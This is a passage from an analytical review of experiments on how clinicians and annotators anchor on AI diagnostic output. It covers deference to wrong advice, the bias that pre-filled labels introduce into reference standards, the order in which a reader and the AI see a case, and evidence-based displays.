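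This measure can count people as deferring to the AI when they simply didn't know the answer. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing any image correctly. The chance of getting two images wrong is 0.885², or 78%. Most such physicians would therefore count as deferential if the AI was wrong on two images and they got at least one of the others right. Students may have appeared more deferential partly because they recognised fewer skin diseases. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's output. Counting how often each person typed the AI's wrong diagnosis would avoid this problem.

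### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half the participants answered with the AI's output on the screen, then reconsidered after it disappeared. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues state that this order led to worse outcomes for both lay people and physicians when the AI was wrong. The detailed results mainly support a narrower claim about deference. Seeing the AI's output first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this was not significant after adjustment. The largest rise among physicians was 19 percentage points, for those who saw written reasons.

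The 153 physicians were divided into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is a difference of roughly four people. Final accuracy over all the images didn't depend on the order in either population. But an average could hide harm from wrong advice, because deferring more to the AI improves accuracy on the images where it is right.

The lead author, Orson Xu, told Columbia DBMI that even physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw written reasons first. If so, physicians' resistance to wrong advice may depend on having their own diagnosis to compare with the AI's. Xu gave Zewe a similar explanation, saying that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

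Looking at the image first doesn't seem to be enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. The 220 physicians in the experiment on boxes and typical examples had to open each X-ray before the advice appeared, but they didn't have to write down a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, only about a quarter of their final diagnoses were correct. The experiment with altered mammogram categories suggested that even writing down an answer first may give little protection.

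### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether a list of alternative diagnoses helps radiologists, who might anchor on a single one. In their randomised experiment, 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed 20 published cases. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images.

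The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. A second saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short comment, and a third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. They counted a radiologist as following wrong advice if the radiologist typed the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or the first diagnosis on its list.

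| Advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed, explanation correct | Wrong diagnoses followed, explanation incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 cases | +5.0 points | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | +2.5 | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 | No such cases | 30.4% |

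Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significantly different from zero, and it was significantly larger than the gains from the other two kinds of advice. The list was slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning (209 words on average, compared with 189), so length doesn't explain the reasoning's advantage over the list.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. The comparison with the single diagnosis supports this less than the comparison with the list does, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Radiologists who saw the reasoning may have been better at finding the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, but these figures don't show that. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step.

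GPT-4's accuracy also differed, which is a larger problem for the comparison with the list. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in three more cases (15% of the total) than the step-by-step diagnosis, and this could by itself account for much of the 9.7-point difference between the groups. Step-by-step reasoning remained ahead when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct.

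They also looked separately at the cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. In these cases, the radiologists scored 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the steps, compared with 77.6% without AI. Scores this high suggest that nearly all the advice there was right. The list therefore seems harmless when its first diagnosis is correct, but this comparison provides little evidence about what happens when it is wrong.

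The high rates at which radiologists followed the list's mistakes come from only seven cases, so one especially tempting wrong diagnosis could have raised them considerably. GPT-4 also didn't make the same mistakes with every kind of advice. Still, rates of 63% and 80% are far above 30%, the opposite of what one would expect if alternatives reduced anchoring.

### Why alternatives may fail to help

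Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. They cite research on how people judge whether a *fault tree*, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, is complete.

Missing diagnoses can't fully explain these rates, though. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second on the list. If every radiologist had chosen it in those cases, they could have followed the wrong first choice in at most four of the seven cases, or 57%. The actual rates were higher, so some radiologists must have chosen the wrong diagnosis even though the correct one was listed directly below it.

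GPT-4's comments on its list of diagnoses may have made the first one more convincing. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many tumours in the liver. She had a melanoma that began in the eye. GPT-4's list started with "metastatic carcinoma", a different kind of cancer that has spread, and didn't include melanoma. The list also gave four other diagnoses, with reasons why each was less likely, mostly that it would not explain the disease elsewhere in the body.

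These four objections are reasonable, but the liver tumours that count against the alternatives fit melanoma as well as carcinoma. Because the list gives sound arguments against other diseases and none against the first diagnosis, a radiologist who checks it may become more confident in that diagnosis.

This fits two earlier results. Giving students a shorter list of possible ECG diagnoses did not weaken the influence of the diagnosis researchers had suggested. Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that family physicians who saw their own diagnosis on a list took this as confirmation. An unordered list that gave the best evidence for each diagnosis might work differently, but Spitzer and colleagues did not test one.

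### Whether clinicians can check the reasons

A clinician has to check whether the feature cited in the explanation is in the image and whether it supports the diagnosis over other possible diagnoses. Separating these two checks makes the results easier to reconcile. A lay person can see that a mole is uneven but can't judge what that implies. A doctor without specialist training in radiology can often find a hazy patch but may not know which details distinguish pneumonia from heart failure. Specialists can check both, provided the explanation gives them something specific to examine.

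Expertise alone is therefore not enough to catch a wrong AI diagnosis. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's lists were specialists, and they still followed most of the wrong first diagnoses. A specific reason doesn't help either if nobody examines it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the AI more when it explained its own. The extra confidence is useful when the AI is right, but when the AI is wrong, it may discourage dermatologists from making the check that would reveal the mistake.

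The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment could also check many of the reasons without interpreting an image. For the woman with the painful eye, the written description already mentioned the mass, the liver tumours and the diseased bones, and GPT-4's step-by-step explanation largely repeated these facts and argued from them. The success of step-by-step explanations is good evidence that readers can use reasoning that is written out, but weaker evidence that they could have noticed if the AI had misread a feature in a scan.

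Differences in the written reasons matter too. Kayser and colleagues found that accurate descriptions made wrong advice more persuasive. But radiologists who saw GPT-4's lists followed the wrong diagnoses less often when the explanations were correct, though this may reflect the particular cases, since only seven lists were wrong. A short explanation written to fit a fixed label also differs from one that a model writes while working towards a diagnosis, because the model may abandon a diagnosis that doesn't fit the evidence.

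### The clinicians' own reasons

None of these experiments analysed the features that clinicians themselves would have cited for or against the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues recorded diagnoses, confidence and opinions about referral. Kayser and colleagues recorded whether participants thought the AI's finding was present and how useful they found the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues recorded typed diagnoses.

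We therefore can't tell how written reasons increased agreement. Xu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "irregular border" can lead people to reinterpret an ambiguous mole to fit the AI's reasoning. That would be the same kind of change Norman and colleagues found when a patient's history led radiologists to report extra signs of bronchiolitis. But a person could also see the border as before and agree because the text sounded expert.

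Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking participants whether a mole's border is irregular before and after showing them the label "melanoma", either alone or with a sentence about the border. If the sentence made more people call the border irregular, including people who rejected the label, it would have changed how they described the border as well as the diagnosis.

The experiment with 220 physicians came closest to collecting such evidence. The AI's advice included findings as well as a diagnosis, and physicians could accept this text, edit it or replace it with their own. The researchers scored only whether the final diagnosis was correct. The physicians' findings would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a physician who kept the AI's sentence about a hazy patch might have seen the patch or might just not have deleted the sentence.

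## Expert annotation with a label already on the screen

The experiments on AI explanations did not collect clinicians' own reasons, but experts record features by the thousand when they annotate images for AI developers. Developers train a model to reproduce some of these annotations and test it on the rest. A model with 90% accuracy has matched the annotators' labels on 90% of the test images. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" because annotators' habits, and even their software, influence their labels. The choice of annotators matters too. In *Are pathologist-defined labels reproducible?* (2020), new labels for the same images changed both the trained models and their test scores.

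Annotators often see a label before they start. Annotating from scratch is slow, so a developer may have a model fill in the labels and ask experts to correct them. Other developers give annotators the biopsy result so that nobody gets the diagnosis wrong.

### When experts correct a model's labels

*Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues, 2020) tested how well experts correct labels that are already filled in. Ten pathology experts first looked for mitotic figures (dividing cells) in images of dog skin tumours without help. At least two weeks later, they corrected labels that they believed a computer had made. The researchers had removed 20% of the true mitotic figures from these labels and added the same number of false ones. The table gives the share of the altered cells that experts counted as mitotic figures.

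| Altered cells | Without labels | With pre-filled labels |
|---|---|---|
| False figure added, easy to recognise as false | 14% | 71% |
| False figure added, medium | 17% | 77% |
| False figure added, hard to recognise as false | 26% | 84% |
| True figure removed, hard to spot | 26% | 18% |
| True figure removed, medium | 43% | 26% |
| True figure removed, easy to spot | 66% | 41% |

The same experts judged the same cells both times, so differences between cells can't explain the result. A missing label also seems to have made them less likely to mark a cell, much as mammogram readers who used AI missed unmarked cancers.

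The experts' overall agreement with the reference still rose, from 0.43 to 0.70, but the pre-filled labels already contained 80% of the reference figures, so an expert who changed nothing would have scored well. Classifiers trained on the corrected labels also did better than those trained on the unaided ones. Marzahl and colleagues note that they added as many figures as they removed, which may have prevented a visible bias. A real model may miss far more cells than it falsely marks.

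Experts did much better with cells that are easy to tell apart. In samples from horses with asthma, they corrected 78% of the cells that the researchers had labeled as the wrong type. Without labels, they classified 86% correctly.

### How a model's score can rise without the model improving

Suppose a model judges whether the heart is enlarged on 100 chest X-rays and gets 20 wrong. Doctors who never see its answers, and who make no mistakes themselves, would give it a score of 80%. Other doctors start from the model's answers, correct 10 of the errors and overlook the other 10. Those 10 errors are now in the reference, so the model agrees with it on 90 images. In general, if annotators never spoil a correct answer,

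measured accuracy = a + k(1 − a)

where a is the model's true accuracy and k is the share of its errors that annotators keep. Here that gives 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.

A better model can score lower than a worse one. Suppose another model gets only 12 X-rays wrong, none of them among the 10 where the reference is wrong. Its true accuracy is 88%, but scoring it against the reference adds those 10 as errors and lowers its score to 78%. A developer who trusted this reference would choose the worse model. Training on the same labels would also teach the next model to repeat the 10 errors.

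*Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* (Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely models and experts agreed when outlining two air-filled parts of the skull on CT scans, the mastoid (behind the ear) and the sphenoid sinus (behind the nose). It measures overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes, so identical outlines score 1. The researchers originally compared the models' outlines only with outlines that experts had made by correcting the models' output. While revising the paper, they added a comparison with outlines that two experts drew from scratch without seeing that output.

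| Comparison | Mastoid | Sphenoid |
|---|---|---|
| Model and an expert correcting its outline | 0.95–0.97 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Model and an expert drawing from scratch | 0.81 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Two experts correcting the same outline | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Two experts drawing from scratch | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The experts drew from scratch on only 8 of the 28 mastoid cases and 10 of the 17 sphenoid scans, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Some of the gap is also harmless, because an expert who accepts the displayed edge gets a perfect match, which two people tracing an irregular edge by hand never achieve.

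The last row is therefore a useful benchmark. The model agreed with the experts on the mastoid about as well as they agreed with each other. It agreed less well on the sphenoid, where the experts' outlines were on average 2.0 to 2.6 mL larger than the model's. The scores from corrected outlines were similar for both parts of the skull, so they would not have revealed this difference.

The same thing can happen with text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), paid online workers sorted quotations from community discussions by theme. The language model GPT-4's average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.47 against labels from workers who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who had. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers endorsed was 8% when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the suggestions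 were already highlighted. Researchers usually take agreement between annotators as a sign of reliability, but these workers agreed partly because they had all seen the same suggestions. The workers weren't experts, and many of the themes were matters of opinion, so the effect on doctors could be smaller.

Pathologists who extracted information from written cancer reports for *Digital Registrar* showed no such effect. They annotated 893 reports with a language model's answers filled in and 196 without, and average kappa differed by only 0.015. The findings were already in words, which leaves less to interpret than an image does. The average can also hide anchoring if the model was usually right, because the pathologists would then have had few wrong answers to accept.

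### The same answers scored against two references

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) changed only the reference. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, in which the joint wears down. Developers sometimes use non-experts with AI support because specialists are expensive. Each student did the task with and without AI, in random order, 28 days apart. In the AI session, students ticked the features they saw, such as bony spurs, and gave a diagnosis. They then saw the AI's answer and a heatmap, and could change their minds.

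Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), and grade 1 means doubtful. The 50 images came from a public collection, where 25 were labeled grade 0 and 25 were labeled grades 2 to 4. The researchers had trained the AI on other images from the collection and selected the 50 so that its output would differ from the labels on 15.

A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images independently, without seeing the collection's labels or the answers given by the AI and the students. After discussing their disagreements, they called 23 of the 50 images doubtful. They also changed five labels from healthy to osteoarthritis and none in the other direction. The main analysis left out the doubtful images.

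| Reference | Images | Students without AI | Students with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection's labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| Radiology panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 77.8% |

With the collection's labels, AI significantly improved the students' accuracy (p = 0.002). With the panel's labels, the gain was half as large and not significant (p = 0.18), although accuracy still improved slightly between the answers students gave just before and just after seeing the AI's output (p = 0.046).

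The AI's own score rose by almost eight points, about half of which comes from leaving out the doubtful images. On the remaining 27, the published counts imply that the AI agreed with the collection's labels on 20 (74.1%) and with the panel on 21 (77.8%). A program that always answered "osteoarthritis" would have matched even the higher score, because the panel found osteoarthritis in 21 of the 27 knees. If the doubtful images are kept, the AI's accuracy is 70% when they count as healthy and 60% when they count as diseased.

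Most of the students' apparent gain also came from the doubtful images. Judged by the collection's labels, seeing the AI's answer improved accuracy by 7.7 points on these images and by 2.5 on the rest. The AI was moving students towards the collection's label on knees that the panel couldn't classify, which counted as improvement. Over-reliance, where a student ends up agreeing with a wrong AI answer, fell from 15.6% with the collection's labels to 7.8% with the panel's. Limiting the scoring to the panel's 27 images, while keeping the collection's labels, accounts for about half of that fall.

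Baltay and colleagues don't claim that the panel was right. Its members agreed poorly before their discussion (kappa was 0.18 for the five grades), and they may have graded more severely than the collection's readers. The researchers also checked whether the AI shared the collection's errors, and found that it agreed with the collection less often on disputed images (17 of 28) than on the others (18 of 22). The study measures how much the choice of reference matters. It can't be used to estimate how often a label on the screen gets into a reference, because the panel worked without AI and the students' answers were never used as one.

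### When the annotator knows the right answer

A correct label can also cause problems, because an annotator who knows the answer may report signs that nobody could recognise from the image alone. In *Information mismatch in PHH3-assisted mitosis annotation leads to interpretation shifts* (Ganz, Marzahl and colleagues, 2024), 13 pathologists marked mitotic figures in tissue with the standard stain, and later repeated the task with a second stain that highlights dividing cells. Each pathologist's agreement with the rest rose from an F1 score of 0.53 to 0.74.

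The pathologists could put cells that were identifiable only in the second stain into a separate category, and the researchers excluded these. Even so, at least six pathologists marked 308 cells that had not reached this level of agreement before. Three pathologists then examined these cells in the standard stain alone, and at least two of the three judged 172 of them unrecognisable. (The three often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.20.)

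The more consistent labels didn't help an AI that received only the standard images. Its average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, was 0.64 when the researchers trained and tested it on the original labels and 0.61 with the new ones. For an AI that received images of both stains, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.81. The new labels were probably closer to the biological truth, but they depended on information that the standard image often lacked.

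Ganz and colleagues attribute the extra cells to hindsight bias, the tendency to think something was obvious once one knows the answer. This bias is a familiar problem in court. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, describe a lawsuit over a chest X-ray that a radiologist had called normal. After a later scan revealed a large mass, a second radiologist looked at the original X-ray and could see the mass there.

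Their own experiment tested whether such knowledge changes what radiologists can see, or only what they say. Thirty-four radiologists viewed mammograms for three seconds each and rated how confident they were that the abnormality was a mass or a calcification (a calcium deposit). Each mammogram was shown at five levels of visual noise, graininess that hid details. In some blocks the images started clear and became noisier, and in others the order was reversed. Six mammograms appeared in random order at each level, so a radiologist couldn't repeat the previous answer.

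Schill and colleagues used the ratings to calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen calcification a more calcification-like rating than a randomly chosen mass. Guessing gives 0.5. On the noisiest images, radiologists were slightly better at telling the abnormalities apart when they had seen the clear versions first (AUC 0.60) than when they hadn't (AUC 0.55, p = 0.005). The researchers did not separately report whether the radiologists became more confident.

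Some radiologists may have recognised a breast and remembered the answer, although the researchers grouped mammograms with similar outlines to make this harder. Annotators who receive a biopsy result also differ from these radiologists because they have read a diagnosis but haven't seen a clearer image. A closer comparison is the finding that experts reported more of the obvious features in patient photographs when they knew the diagnosis.

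### Reasons for a diagnosis the annotators already knew

For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 14 dermatologists explained 3,611 skin images. The researchers told them each diagnosis beforehand to avoid losing data to misdiagnoses. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the other 13 each annotated 200 to 300 lesions. A feature went into the reference if either of two annotators chose it.

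The AI learned to predict these features and diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two features of melanoma. Its training examples therefore consisted of features that dermatologists cite to justify a known diagnosis, which may differ from the features they would report in an undiagnosed lesion. For an ambiguous feature, the difference could be large. Ideally, the AI learns the probability

P(cited) = m × P(cited | told melanoma) + (1 − m) × P(cited | told mole)

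where m is the probability that a lesion with this appearance is a melanoma. Suppose dermatologists cite a faint streak at the edge 80% of the time when told "melanoma" and 20% when told "mole". If the rest of the lesion makes melanoma 90% likely, the AI gives the streak a probability of 74%. If melanoma is only 10% likely, the same streak gets 26%. (These figures are invented.) The streak then looks like a reason for the diagnosis, when the AI has partly inferred it from the rest of the lesion. If that inference is wrong, the AI may still offer the reasons that an expert would have given for the wrong diagnosis.

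Hiding the biopsy result would reduce this problem but not remove it, because annotators would form their own suspicions. Radiologists in the bronchiolitis study changed several features together even when they had no patient history.

One item on the dermatologists' list, "melanoma simulator," clearly depended on knowing the diagnosis. The term means a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, so an annotator can hardly use it with confidence before knowing that the mole is harmless. One annotator chose it for most of the moles, and it became the AI's most common explanation for calling a lesion a mole. Many clinicians who later used the AI disagreed with that explanation.

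The AI's other explanations may have been closer to what clinicians see for themselves. Before receiving any AI support, clinicians in the reader study diagnosed lesions and chose features from the same list. Their choices overlapped with the AI's about as much as with one another's (Dice scores of 0.27 and 0.28). But both scores are low, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the diagnosis. To measure that effect, some dermatologists would have to annotate the same lesions without the biopsy result.

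The explanations can be useful even if they are partly justifications. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, extended the AI and tested it with 76 dermatologists. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its reasons. They saw the reasons in a later session with the same images, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

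### Keeping the label out of the reference

Developers can use a model or an extra test to find candidates and still have experts judge them without seeing its result. For *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (2022), a pathologist marked mitotic figures and a similar number of lookalikes, and a model searched for cells the pathologist had missed. A second pathologist classified all the candidates with the labels hidden, and a third settled disagreements, also without seeing the labels. This prevents the earlier labels from influencing later judgments, but the second and third pathologists never see a cell that both the first pathologist and the model missed.

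Ganz and colleagues propose a similar procedure for their second stain. They would mix lookalikes into the set as well, because experts who know that every candidate tested positive might lower their standards.

Annotation takes longer if the labels are hidden throughout. AI assistance cut the average time for outlining the mastoid by 86.5% in the study by Ionescu and colleagues, so few developers will want to give it up. They can still use it for the training images and have experts annotate the test images from scratch. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, two senior radiologists set the reference for 229 CT scans without access to the AI's output, and consulted it afterwards only to analyse errors.

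When the aim is to collect reasons, annotators could list the features they see before learning the diagnosis, then make a second list afterwards. Developers who kept both lists could train a model on the features experts reported before they knew the diagnosis, and still use the biopsy result as the reference for the diagnosis itself.

Published papers often don't report what annotators knew. *The accuracy and quality of image-based artificial intelligence for muscle-invasive bladder cancer* reviewed 21 studies. In two, the annotators knew the pathology result, and twelve did not specify whether annotators worked blind. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, the reviewers who set the reference standard for the field test knew the AI's output. They found four high-risk lesions that the AI had missed, so they did not simply copy it, but this does not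 show how many of its other errors they accepted.

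## Ways of presenting an AI diagnosis to a clinician

Annotators can work without seeing an AI label, but clinicians who use AI have to see its output at some point. Hospitals and developers can choose when the output appears and what appears beside it. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements: clinicians see the output with the case (AI-first), only after making an initial judgement (reader-first), or only if they ask for it.

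### Reading the image before seeing the AI's output

Clinicians who read the image first can compare their own judgement with the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each read 40 X-rays of dogs. For each of 33 findings, they stated whether it was present, how likely it was and whether they would want a second opinion. A working AI system gave every finding a confidence score and displayed a red flag if the score was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it after entering their first answers, which they could then revise.

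Unlike most AI experiments, this one recorded individual findings. Radiologists who saw the AI's output before reading the image reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who read the image first. Findings close to the 60% confidence threshold for flagging give clearer evidence of anchoring, because the AI was almost as confident about those just below the threshold as about those just above it.

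| AI's confidence | Flag | Reported by AI-first radiologists | Reported by reader-first radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

Findings above the threshold were probably present slightly more often, which could explain some of the increase in both groups, but not why it was 28 points in one and 15 in the other. The flags seem to have influenced non-urgent findings most. AI-first radiologists reported 76% of these when the AI flagged them, compared with 65% for reader-first radiologists. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

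Reading the image before seeing the AI's diagnosis gave radiologists only slight protection against the AI's mistakes. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who saw the AI's diagnosis first were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. Those who read the image first were right 94% and 66% of the time. The four-point advantage when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance.

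Reader-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's flags, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the flags. They therefore avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed many useful corrections, since the AI was more accurate overall (94%, compared with their 90%). They also found the AI less useful than the AI-first group did, and were less likely to want a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

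Other clinicians have been much more willing to change a first answer. In the experiment with altered mammogram categories, radiologists abandoned a correct first rating in about a third of the readings where the AI's category was wrong. They had only one category to change, usually by a single step, whereas the veterinary radiologists would have had to revisit 33 answers. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior endocrinologists reconsidered written cases after reading an AI system's diagnoses. When a doctor's first diagnosis was wrong and differed from the AI's, the doctor corrected it in 35% to 47% of cases.

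*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if the AI goes before or after the physician. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate with them. They scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, but the difference wasn't significant. With conventional resources alone, they scored 75%. AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the parts of the test about the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026).

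The physicians also listed findings for and against each diagnosis they considered. The order made almost no difference to their scores on this part (0.37 points, p = 0.74). But the graders judged only whether the evidence was reasonable, so two physicians could cite different findings and get the same score. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. Showing the AI's output early is likely to do better in a trial where the AI is this accurate.

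### When the AI's error rate decides the matter

If reading the image before seeing the AI's diagnosis makes clinicians less likely to follow the AI, this order will help when the AI is wrong and hurt when it is right. Which order produces more correct diagnoses then depends on how often the AI is wrong.

| Order | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Correct per 1,000 cases, AI wrong on 10% | Correct per 1,000 cases, AI wrong on 20% |
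|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 95% | 30% | 885 | 820 |
| Reader first | 92% | 55% | 883 | 846 |

Reading first costs 3 percentage points when the AI is right and gains 25 when it is wrong. The two orders give equal totals when

error rate = loss when the AI is right / (loss when the AI is right + gain when the AI is wrong)

This is 3 / (3 + 25), or about 10.7%. Clinicians do better if they see a more accurate AI's output before reading the image and a less accurate AI's output afterwards.

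The break-even point is much higher in Fogliato and colleagues' results. Radiologists who read first did 2 points worse when the AI was right and 4 points better when it was wrong, so the AI would have to be wrong on about a third of findings before reading first helped overall. It was wrong on about 6%. The break-even estimate is very uncertain, though, because a gain of 10 points instead of 4 would lower it to about 17%.

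Hospitals would also need to know the AI's error rate for their own patients. The AI in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment did well on about half the images and badly on many from unfamiliar collections. A hospital that relied on the average from the developer's test images could therefore misjudge whether its own error rate is above or below the break-even point.

AI-first and reader-first clinicians can also make similar numbers of errors but different kinds. In the example with a 10% error rate, AI-first clinicians make 115 errors, 70 of them on cases where the AI is also wrong. Reader-first clinicians make 117 errors, but only 45 on those cases. When the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, nobody sees a disagreement that would prompt a second look. A hospital might therefore prefer the reader-first approach despite the two extra errors, because colleagues are more likely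 to notice the mistakes.

### Reference images of the suggested disease

An AI system can also display confirmed examples of the disease it suggests. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a display with the AI's label and four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as showing the same condition. The examples are meant to remind clinicians what the condition looks like, so they can check whether the patient's X-ray looks similar.

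Sixty-nine physicians, including 25 radiologists, each read 12 chest X-rays and chose the most important finding from 14 options. They read three X-rays with each display. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

| Display | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label and four reference images | 69% | 27% |
| Label and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
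| Label alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

Adding reference images to the AI's label raised accuracy by five percentage points when the AI was right but did not change it when the AI was wrong. The five-point gain could be due to chance, because the standard errors were about six points. With reference images, accuracy was 70% when the AI was right, which Solomon and colleagues mistakenly give as the overall figure. Because the AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays, overall accuracy was about 55%, compared with 52% for the label alone and 38% without AI.

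They conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, because the physicians were about as accurate then as they were without AI. But their accuracy without AI was too low to fall much, as it was for the physicians who diagnosed skin images.

The four reference images all support the AI's label, as the similar skin images did in the melanoma experiment. If the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia for the breathless seventy-year-old woman, X-rays of heart failure might look at least as similar to hers as the reference images do. To add them, the system would have to choose a plausible alternative diagnosis, and the doctor would have to look at twice as many images. Solomon and colleagues did not test a display with both sets of images.

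### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems should stop giving a single recommendation. In his approach, *evaluative AI*, users choose which possibilities to consider, and the system provides evidence for and against each. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach of "recommend and defend". Because evaluative AI doesn't suggest a diagnosis, clinicians have less to anchor on.

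*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to skin images, with positive and negative evidence for each possible diagnosis. It uses a measure called the weight of evidence, which is usually the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

weight of evidence = log₂ [P(feature | diagnosis) / P(feature | other diagnoses)]

Suppose the woman could have only heart failure or pneumonia, and an enlarged heart appears in 60% of patients with heart failure and 15% of those with pneumonia. The ratio is 4, so the enlarged heart has a weight of +2 for heart failure and −2 for pneumonia. If a patch on only one side appears in 20% and 40% respectively, its weight is −1 for heart failure and +1 for pneumonia. The total for heart failure is +1, which doubles its odds if the two features are independent. (These percentages are invented.)

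The doctor can now see that the heart counts against pneumonia, which an explanation of the label "pneumonia" might leave out. But the system still has to identify the features, and if it mistakes a normal heart for an enlarged one, the evidence will be wrong for both diagnoses. Doctors may be less inclined to question a wrong feature than a wrong diagnosis, because a feature looks like an observation.

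*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports a behavioural experiment in which participants saw evidence only if they requested it. They made little use of the evidence, and it did not significantly improve their decisions. Clinicians might be more interested in evidence about their own patients, but many would also have less time to look at it.

Everett and colleagues' system ranked possible diagnoses and gave physicians supporting and conflicting evidence for each. Both groups of physicians could see the evidence, so the trial can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the recommendations. This matters because listing alternatives doesn't seem to prevent anchoring on its own. Shorter lists didn't help the ECG students, and radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice more often when it came with four alternatives.

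### Experts' explanations compared with the AI's

Displays of evidence also have to include reasons that clinicians find useful. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians about ten written cases of people who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible causes were an epileptic seizure, fainting and a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has a psychological cause. The physicians gave and explained their own diagnosis before rating three explanations from an AI system.

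One kind of explanation named two features that supported the AI's diagnosis. Another described how the diagnosis would change if certain features were different, and a third gave features that made the other diagnoses unlikely. The physicians found the first kind the clearest and most plausible, but for all three, they mostly said they wouldn't use a similar explanation with a colleague.

In their own explanations, the physicians most often said that the case was typical of the disease. Less often they ruled out other diagnoses, and less often still they listed symptoms. They often combined these approaches. One physician, for example, called the patient's history and seizure typical and added that nothing pointed to another diagnosis. The AI never compared the case as a whole with a typical one. Reference images might be one way to support this comparison.

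The physicians often ruled out other diagnoses themselves, but they gave low ratings to the AI's arguments for ruling them out. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the system was and objected that it used the same kinds of argument for every case. An expert may also have checked many signs before ruling out a diagnosis, whereas the AI gave two features for each one it ruled out.

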